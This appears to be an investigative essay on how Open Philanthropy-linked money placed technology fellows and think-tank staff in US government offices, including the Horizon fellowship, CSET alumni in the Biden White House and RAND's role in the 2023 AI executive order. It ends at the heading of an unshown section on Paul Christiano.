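Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its call for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reprinted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). Applicants should know their area of technology well but need no policy experience. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told the podcaster Jordan Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that Horizon tries to select for "public service motivation and ambition" and takes lawyers as well as machine-learning PhDs.

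Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online, on how the federal government works and how to write for officials. They spend April and May looking for a placement. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. The offices then choose whom to take. Horizon's introductions can influence where fellows go, but most fellows receive several offers and choose among them. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. The previous year's notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, claimed 100%.

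Offices want fellows partly because Congress has little technical staff. In the 1990s it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Lobbyists, companies and outside groups now provide technical expertise instead, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A Horizon fellow is a full-time specialist whose salary does not come out of the office's budget. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he broadly favours such fellowships but asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire.

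For 2027, Horizon offers base salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, plus $17,000 each towards benefits. Terms last six months for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, and a year for the others. A second term is possible, so Horizon can pay someone in a government office for two years. Horizon expects senior fellows, a new grade, to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers, though the government does not pay them. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

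In the original programme, the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all had to agree to a second term. Open Philanthropy could therefore have refused to renew a fellow whose work it disliked. No one has reported that it did so, and by October 2023 its spokesman Mike Levine was describing extensions as a choice for fellows and hosts.

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The figure includes policy jobs outside government, so the share who became government employees may be much lower. When an office hires a fellow, Horizon stops paying their salary and the fellowship becomes a past job. The office also shows that it values the fellow enough to pay the salary itself.

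Horizon's arrangements for agency fellows seem inconsistent with the 1970 personnel law that Politico and Lazzaro cited as the programme's legal basis. The law requires the lending organisation to have employed the person for at least 90 days before the placement, but Horizon starts paying a full-time salary when the placement begins. Some agency fellows therefore probably entered by another route. In 2021 Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly through a scholarship and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required.

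### The money

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort in January 2022. Of the 15 fellows listed on its grant page, ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, including two each to the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Three went to federal agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Pentagon's policy office. Two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the other to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

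This money went to fellows, some of their hosts, and the cost of running the programme. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* was therefore not quite right to call it Horizon's seed funding in November 2025. Horizon itself received a separate $11.8 million gift from Good Ventures, which the Examiner dates to 2023.

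Tax filings suggest that Horizon received the gift a year earlier. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses data from those filings, lists Horizon's 2022 revenue as $11,937,990. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from the same kind of filings, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. These add up to exactly Horizon's 2022 revenue, so they were almost certainly its entire income in its first year.

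| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.7 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $19.9 million |

Grantable lists no grant from Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy for 2024. About $11.2 million of that year's $13.1 million came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds: National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. Donors to such a fund give money to the charity and later recommend where it should go, and the public filing names the charity but not the donor. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages such funds. Grantable dates this grant to 2022, but that year must be wrong for Horizon's accounts, since the two gifts from its first funders already make up all of its 2022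 revenue.

Traceable money from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's action fund made up about 73% of everything Horizon had received by the end of 2023, and about 41% by the end of 2024. The true share could be higher if Moskovitz and Tuna also gave through donor-advised funds, or if other donors gave on Open Philanthropy's advice. Horizon could now survive without its old backers for some time. Its reserves at the end of 2024 would cover nearly four years of spending at that year's rate, and Grantable lists the Good Ventures gift as general support, which recipients can usually spend as they choose. Outsiders cannot tell whether Horizon has found new backers or is receiving money from the old ones by a less visible route. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, a claim that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the filings.

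### Politico's investigation

When Brendan Bordelon published his article in October 2023, Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two important committees.

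| Office | Fellow's field | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | Heinrich decides his policy; the fellow always works under senior aides |
| Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No response |
| Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement" in AI and works mainly on a biotechnology commission |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Blumenthal makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow worked on licensing |
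| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired them |

Open Philanthropy had therefore paid, directly or through Horizon, for people who worked very close to the senators in charge of AI. Bordelon also wrote, on weaker evidence, that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills." He cited Open Philanthropy's description of a congressional fellow's duties, which includes drafting legislation, and photographs of the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023. The description was written in 2021, before any fellow had started work. The photographs show that the fellows had access, but not that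 they wrote anything.

The offices' replies do not settle the matter either. Senators can depend on whoever explains the technology and sets out the options, even if they surely make every decision themselves, as Heinrich's and Blumenthal's staff stressed. Of the six offices, Young's and the Senate Commerce Committee's gave the most useful answers because they described the fellow's work, which in both cases was mostly on something other than rules for advanced AI.

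The critics Bordelon quoted also worried about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential risk would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might pay attention to AI only once. If he was right, a fellow could affect the outcome just by influencing which problem an office took up first. Testing this would require comparing what offices worked on before and after a fellow arrived, which Politico did not attempt.

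### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton of POGO, who saw a conflict of interest in Horizon's case, told Politico that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is too strong for Horizon, because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company and Politico identified only one fellow who had come straight from an AI company. The claim of a financial conflict depends on whether the laws that fellows might promote would enrich OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with links to Open Philanthropy and its donors.

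Licensing was the main example in 2023. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the leaders. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies with vast resources and give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems. Both effects are possible, because a threshold that spares small developers can still make it harder for one of them to grow into a rival of OpenAI.

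OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners." This disagreement makes it less likely that anyone placed fellows to win a particular law for both companies. It does not resolve Stretton's wider objection, which applies to a funder with policy goals even if it has no financial ones.

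David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned with disclosure. He told Politico that using Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared independent.

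Deliberate concealment is unlikely, since Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship and published the names and hosts of the whole first cohort. But Skaggs's demand for full disclosure applies regardless of motive. The Senate's form does not require Horizon's funders to be named. Donor-advised funds have since made those funders harder to identify, because Horizon's tax filings often list only the name of another charity.

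Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. The filings suggest that Open Philanthropy had provided most of the money Horizon had raised so far. Levine would not give a total for spending on fellows after the first grant, and said the number was "in flux".

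Both men pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows. That answers anyone shocked by the practice itself better than it answers Stretton, who objected to fellows working on subjects in which their own funder has a stake.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even while Horizon's founders were running the programme as Open Philanthropy's consultants. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applications suggests a more active role. In it, Open Philanthropy said that outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications" and that "we" would introduce applicants to hiring managers. Levine's account could still be accurate if the consultants did this work on Open Philanthropy's behalf, but they would have been choosing people for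 a programme whose purpose and published preferences came from Open Philanthropy.

### Screening and self-selection

The first cohort's organisers preferred people who shared the funder's long-term focus, as their remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum show. The formal call described the programme as for people with an interest in, experience with or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's August 2022 description of the programme required no particular worldview but, according to Politico, said it would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. By October 2023 the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

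Selecting for interest in the subject probably favoured people who were already worried about catastrophic risk, even if the selectors never asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was. People who think the subject is science fiction rarely want to spend a year on it. Someone who had studied the risk and found it small would still have met the criteria.

In 2023, Zwetsloot denied that Horizon screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. His denial is consistent with this history, because Horizon could prefer applicants who hold that belief without requiring it. The 2027 call is for people who want to work on "the hardest problems in emerging technology policy" and does not mention catastrophe or the long term. Outsiders cannot see how the interviewers score candidates, so they have to rely on Horizon's account of that part of the selection.

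People worried about AI may also be more likely to apply, which would tilt the fellowship toward that view even if every interviewer were neutral. In 2025 the effective altruism movement's website listed the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship under "Global catastrophic risks." Readers of that site are much more likely than most engineers or lawyers to think AI could be disastrous. But Horizon also recruits through careers offices at universities including Binghamton and Rutgers. The effect of self-selection depends on how many applicants come from each source and what they believe, and neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner had figures on this.

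The available evidence on fellows' opinions is anecdotal. A person close to Horizon who had socialised with fellows told the Washington Examiner that they held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The newspaper also found that some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and heavy regulation of it. The essays are better evidence because anyone can read them. They show that Horizon does not accept only people who agree with those arguments and favour heavy regulation, but they don't show how common such critics are among fellows. An anonymous survey of applicants and fellows, before and after selection, would cost fairly little and could show how far the fellows' opinions reflect whom Horizon selects rather than who applies.

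### Placements in both parties

By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. The four senators in Politico's article were evenly split between the parties. By July 2026 Horizon counted more than 100 fellows and alumni, so if the Examiner's count is even roughly complete, congressional offices account for only a small part of its work.

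Horizon has also built links with conservative institutions. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) describes an event that Horizon runs with the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank behind a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. People who attended the previous year's workshop now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

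Horizon's placements in both parties make it hard to describe the organisation as an arm of the Democratic Party. They are weaker evidence that it has no policy agenda, because an organisation that wanted influence whoever won elections would also place people in both parties. The offices' choices are also informative, since several Republican offices accepted fellows they could have refused.

Having fellows near important senators also did not guarantee the policies that critics expected. The later Politico article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign by technology companies including IBM, Meta and Nvidia against strict rules for advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once called himself "freaked out" by the most capable systems, now said he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. Fellows may have changed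 smaller provisions or the terms of debate, but Congress was moving away from the general approach that Bordelon's critics had feared.

### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

Export controls on advanced chips drew suspicion next. Many effective altruists support limits on selling these chips to China because they worry about China's military uses of AI and its lack of safeguards on research. National security conservatives often support the same limits for their own reasons. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top-end chips. By November senators had added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

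Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner reported that during the fellow's time there, Banks's office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and received no response. It did not describe the fellow's duties or cite any draft, memo or witness connecting the fellow to the letters or the bill. The timing makes a contribution possible, and perhaps likely if the fellow worked on chips, but the report does not establish one.

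The Examiner had more direct evidence about two other fellows, whose work on export controls Horizon has publicised in profiles. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to her profile. The other went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers those controls, and researched how they might reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue working in government. Neither profile, as the Examiner quotes it, connects a fellow to the GAIN AI Act.

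Congress also had reasons to want tighter export controls that were unrelated to fears about uncontrollable AI. In January 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), under its Republican chairman Michael McCaul, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had circumvented American export controls for more than 20 years and deceived the officials in charge of them. The committee is an imperfect comparison because it hosted the fellow who supported export controls, and the Examiner does not give the dates of her placement. Still, McCaul's complaint was about two decades of trade with China, and a Republican committee had little need for a fellow to suggest it.

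The same committee passed another chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in January 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's select committee on China, said that advanced AI chips were "foundational to economic growth and military power", according to his committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The select committee has also hosted Horizon fellows. An opponent of the bill made a similar accusation of hidden influence in a post, this time blaming anti-Trump Republicans and former Obama and Biden staff. ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared the post, although the bill's sponsor was a Republican committee chairman and 15 other Republicans had joined him.

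All these cases are hard to interpret because of how fellows find placements. Fellows approach offices that work on their subject, and offices pick people who can help with work they already plan to do. A senator who wants to restrict chip sales has good reason to take a fellow who understands chips. Offices with fellows would then produce more chip bills than other offices even if no fellow changed a senator's mind.

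A law that put American buyers first could also help American AI companies obtain chips, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested in 2021. The Examiner did not pursue this financial question, though the benefit would be more concrete than anything in the licensing dispute. It might still be small. Altman has argued that American companies are not short of high-end chips, and if he is right, priority over foreign buyers would help them little.

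Several kinds of record would show whether the fellow in Banks's office played a part:

- the Senate's public reports on outside-paid staff, which should give the dates of the fellowship and the source of the pay
- the office's list of who handled which issues
- early drafts of the bill, with comments, and messages to the Senate lawyers who write legislative text
- memos from the fellow to the senator, along with any proposals that outside groups sent to the office
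- accounts from Banks's staff, the fellow and Warren's office

Of these, only the Senate reports are public, and an office may have failed to file them. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so reporters cannot use it to obtain the rest. It does cover the Bureau of Industry and Security, where a request might turn up the other fellow's research, although agencies can withhold much of their internal advice.

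Even proof that the fellow wrote the draft would not show how much difference the fellow made, because staff often write up ideas that their senator already holds. It would be most useful to compare the bill with what Banks had said or proposed about chip exports before the fellow arrived. If he had already wanted American buyers to come first, the fellow may have contributed little more than technical skill. If the idea first appeared in a memo from the fellow, the case for influence would be much stronger, and it would then matter whether the idea was the fellow's own or had come from Horizon or its donors.

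## RAND, CSET and the Biden White House

Horizon supplies individual specialists to government offices. Open Philanthropy also supported institutions whose researchers advised officials and in several cases became officials. The two that mattered most while Joe Biden was president were CSET, which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money, and RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks. Jason Matheny led CSET, then worked in the White House, and then led RAND.

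### Why Open Philanthropy paid for CSET

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the first grant. The funder expected more frequent demands for government action on AI, and thought the details of that action could greatly affect the technology's benefits and risks. It worried that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. CSET would give officials analysis and briefings, and would "train and prepare" its staff, students and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community." The White House appointments that followed two years later fit this goal.

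Matheny was central to the decision. He had directed IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy had asked people in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they found him credible. It also believed that he "broadly shares our interest" in cost-effective ways of doing good, citing his years in global health. Politico later called him a "luminary in the effective altruist community." Both descriptions come from others, and Matheny may not describe himself that way.

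Helen Toner, a member of CSET's founding team, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Several others on the team came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the federal courts. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for people Washington already trusted, which makes it harder to credit its money with their later influence. Matheny might well have received a White House post if CSET had never existed. A few years at CSET probably made more difference to younger researchers with less government experience.

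Open Philanthropy also worried in 2019 that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might prompt it by drawing attention to the subject. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy made another large grant to CSET that August.

### How much money each institution received

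The first grant to CSET was $55 million over five years. Good Ventures lists another $8 million in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million. Politico's figures of $55 million and $42 million total $97 million, but the difference is too small to affect any argument about CSET's dependence on one donor.

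Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely", and CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. CSET also had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. Baker said that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Even if that is true of every report, an institution that gets nearly all its money from one source still has to think about whether that funding will be renewed.

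The gifts to RAND began after Matheny became its chief executive. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates the first, of $5.5 million, to April 2023. Matheny could spend it at his discretion, and he chose a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. According to Politico, a $10 million gift for biosecurity followed in May. Open Philanthropy later listed a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, probably the same gift after an increase. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, part of it for a new centre on China.

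Reports of RAND's funding differ mainly because they count different gifts.

| Total | Who gave it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| More than $15 million | Politico, October 2023 | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity |
| $16 million | Senator Ted Cruz, September 2024 | $5.5 million and $10.5 million, both for AI and related technology |
| $30 million | Sum of the 2023 gifts | Both AI gifts, and biosecurity at the later figure of $14 million |
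| $56 million | Sum of the gifts listed up to September 2025 | The 2023 gifts and $26 million in later ones |

The later gifts include $5 million that Open Philanthropy lists for 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million, its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* $6 million, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* $2.5 million. The largest gift was $10 million for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. All of these gifts came after Biden signed his executive order, so the 2023 figures are the relevant ones for judging RAND's work on it.

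A donor who lets one person decide how to spend a gift has little control over particular studies, but Open Philanthropy didn't need much because it knew Matheny's priorities and had already backed him at CSET. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that "strict guidelines" prevented any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes. Such guidelines can stop a donor from changing a conclusion, but they are less useful when the donor chooses to back a leader whose conclusions it expects to like.

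### From CSET to the National Security Council

At least four people from CSET took posts in Biden's White House, all of them on the National Security Council's technology staff.

| Person | At CSET | In the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Deputy assistant to the president; deputy director for national security at the White House science office; coordinator for technology and national security at the council |
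| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director, later coordinator, for technology and national security at the council |
| Ben Buchanan | Senior fellow and director of the CyberAI project | Director for technology and national security at the council; White House special adviser for AI |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | Director for technology and national security at the council; the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI policy |

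CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists the titles Matheny held simultaneously. CSET also announced Chhabra's first post. Chhabra later took Matheny's former post as coordinator and is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies transcript *International AI Policy* (2024) describes Buchanan's career path. Khan's is described by ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, and the Institute for Progress's *Saif Khan*.

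All four had worked for an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, but they were also specialists in the subjects they went on to handle. Khan, for instance, had been a technology lawyer and then studied semiconductor and AI policy at CSET. Any administration that wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips would have had reason to hire him.

Still, four people from one young think tank is a lot for a single part of the White House. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a "small team" there that moved early on export controls, before most of the world understood the importance of computing power. In a team that small, colleagues who had worked through the same questions at CSET could do a lot to advance a policy. Buchanan's influence lasted longest. He worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025 and was responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on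 AI, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

CSET also lent people to other parts of the government. CSET's *Lauren Kahn* describes an analyst on assignment to a Pentagon policy office under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A former CSET analyst advised on China and technology at the State Department through a CSET fellowship, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*.

#### How Buchanan was hired

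Buchanan's case is the best documented because the Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

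The reimbursement considerably weakens the financial complaint, because taxpayers bore the cost even though the money passed through a university that Open Philanthropy supported. Horizon, by contrast, pays for its own fellowships. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

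Buchanan's reply does not cover how he was chosen. Matheny picked him, and Buchanan had been on Matheny's founding team at CSET, so the appointment can't count as a second, separate decision by the government that CSET's people were the right ones. Still, people in every field hire former colleagues whose work they know, and Buchanan had already published a book on cybersecurity.

The Washington Examiner also pointed to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House. Buchanan later helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. This shows that the company later agreed with the policy, but not that Anthropic or Moskovitz had asked for it. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them.

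### The licensing proposal

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became head of RAND. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him at the White House, also went straight to RAND, where he was a senior information scientist. Bordelon did not find the moves unusual. He told his colleague Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that the bigger issue was the pair's links to an ideological movement closely associated with the leading AI companies.

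In April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift, Alstott was circulating a detailed plan for Congress to require licences for advanced AI. The aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of the most capable systems. On 19 April he emailed the plan to several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and stressed that it was "not a RAND report". He asked the email's recipients to keep the document, and his name, off the public internet.

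Hiday confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final. That is a reasonable explanation for not publishing a draft, but a less convincing defence of the whole exercise, since congressional staff could act on a draft that critics had no chance to read. It also doesn't easily explain why Alstott asked for his name to be kept off the document.

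The overlap with the gift proves little, because a detailed plan that about 40 congressional staff had received by 19 April was probably well under way before the money arrived. Hiday said that the year's gifts had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about long-term AI risk.

RAND's leaders also argued publicly for licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. So did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose work Open Philanthropy had supported with a grant in 2020. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially in biology, and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, appeared beside him. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already worried.

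Open Philanthropy had funded work at RAND, CSET and CNAS, which could look to a senator like three separate institutions reaching similar conclusions about the danger. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among institutions with unrelated donors, though each might have reached the same view without the money. They also did not agree on everything. Baker said that some CSET researchers emphasised AI's present harms, and a CNAS spokesperson said that the centre took no institutional positions on policy.

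### Who would gain from licensing

Critics suspected that a licensing law would help the companies it was meant to control. Raji had made this argument, and Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favor the existing leaders. Levine answered that those leaders would bear the costs, while start-ups with less dangerous systems would be exempt.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different smaller companies in mind. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. A company that spends billions on AI would hardly notice, and a small developer below the threshold would pay nothing, so Levine is right about both of them. Raji's argument best fits a start-up that is about to train its first very large model and might have become a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the licence would hurt that company.

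Besides adding costs, a licensing system lets the government refuse applications. Alstott's stated aim was to limit the spread of advanced systems. If his plan worked, fewer organisations would have them, and those that already did would face less competition. Supporters could accept this to keep dangerous models out of careless hands, but they would find it harder to argue that the leading companies would gain nothing.

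It is a separate question whether anyone proposed licensing to produce that gain. Levine pointed out that Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI was a grant for safety work, not an investment, so it brought no share of the profits. But there were other links. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and OpenAI and Asana shared a board member. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. None of this shows that money drove the proposal. Even Bordelon said in the interview with Schreckinger that critics believed most of these people sincerely feared existential risk.

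### RAND's part in the executive order

In October 2023, Matheny said at an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October. President Trump has since repealed the order.

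In mid-December, Bordelon reported in Politico on RAND's role, after obtaining a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about its AI work. Senator Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

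The two accounts may be compatible, since a recommendation can take the form of a draft paragraph, which officials can rewrite completely or paste in. The disagreement is over how much of RAND's wording or substance survived, and only a comparison of the drafts with the final order could show that. Matheny used the word "informed", which is a weaker claim than drafting. He was also speaking to his own staff, and the head of a think tank has an incentive to tell employees that their work matters.

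#### What the order required

Section 4 contained the order's main rules for advanced AI. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, had to tell the government about its training and safety test results. The order initially applied this duty to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Cruz objected that the duty covered companies that were only considering building such a model.

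This was a much weaker measure than the licensing that Alstott and Matheny of RAND had urged on Congress. Companies had to report what they were doing but did not need the government's permission to do it. Still, reports on large training runs would give officials information they would need if Congress ever created a licence. The argument about protecting the leading companies is also weaker against a reporting duty, because a report costs less than a licence and gives the government no power to refuse.

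Cruz went further and wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. His letter does not list the six or compare them with the order's text. Even if all six match, the ideas may have reached the order through RAND's drafts, or Alstott may have recommended to the Senate what he knew the White House was already planning. The testimony came less than six weeks before the signing, when much of the long order had presumably been written.

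Buchanan was on the White House staff throughout 2023 and had worked with Matheny, RAND's chief executive, at CSET and in the White House. If RAND's drafts went to Buchanan's team, the people assessing them included Matheny's former colleague. Officials who know an adviser well may catch mistakes that strangers would miss, but they may also share the adviser's assumptions. Other officials and agencies presumably reviewed the text before Biden signed it, and their approval is better evidence of independent judgement than the team's.

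Matheny had also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, a company the order would cover. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee."

#### The concerns inside RAND

Schreckinger reported that some RAND employees feared their institution was being used to insert effective altruism's ideas into policy. Their worry should be taken seriously because they had no obvious interest in damaging RAND. However, it is not evidence that a donor changed a finding, and it is unclear how many of the staff shared it.

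In the same interview, Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted studied, and gave so much that think tanks found it hard to refuse. Researchers who doubted the focus on existential risk were then reluctant to criticise it on the record, he said. He thought this created an "echo chamber". Since his sources wouldn't speak publicly, readers can't check how many there were. But a donor can have this effect without giving any instructions. If a funder pays for ten studies of catastrophic risk and nobody pays for as many on whether the risk is exaggerated, officials will hear more about the first subject even if every author is honest.

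### Reactions in Congress

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee took up part of the complaint in a letter to NIST, the standards agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety, and RAND was the expected recipient. The leaders criticised the lack of an open competition and questioned the quality of much of the field's research. Without a competition, an agency can't show that it compared the alternatives, whatever anyone's motives.

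Cruz's September 2024 letter was more partisan. He presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, and wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic, but neither company controlled it. In other letters that year, Cruz told federal agencies that AI specialists on loan under the 1970 law might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

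Cruz's questions to RAND were better than his accusations. He asked for a detailed account of its role in the order, the names of everyone there who had advised the government on it, and the names of staff whom another organisation had paid for their RAND work. The last question would have covered any Horizon fellows whom Horizon paid to work at RAND. He gave Matheny two weeks to answer.

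## Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

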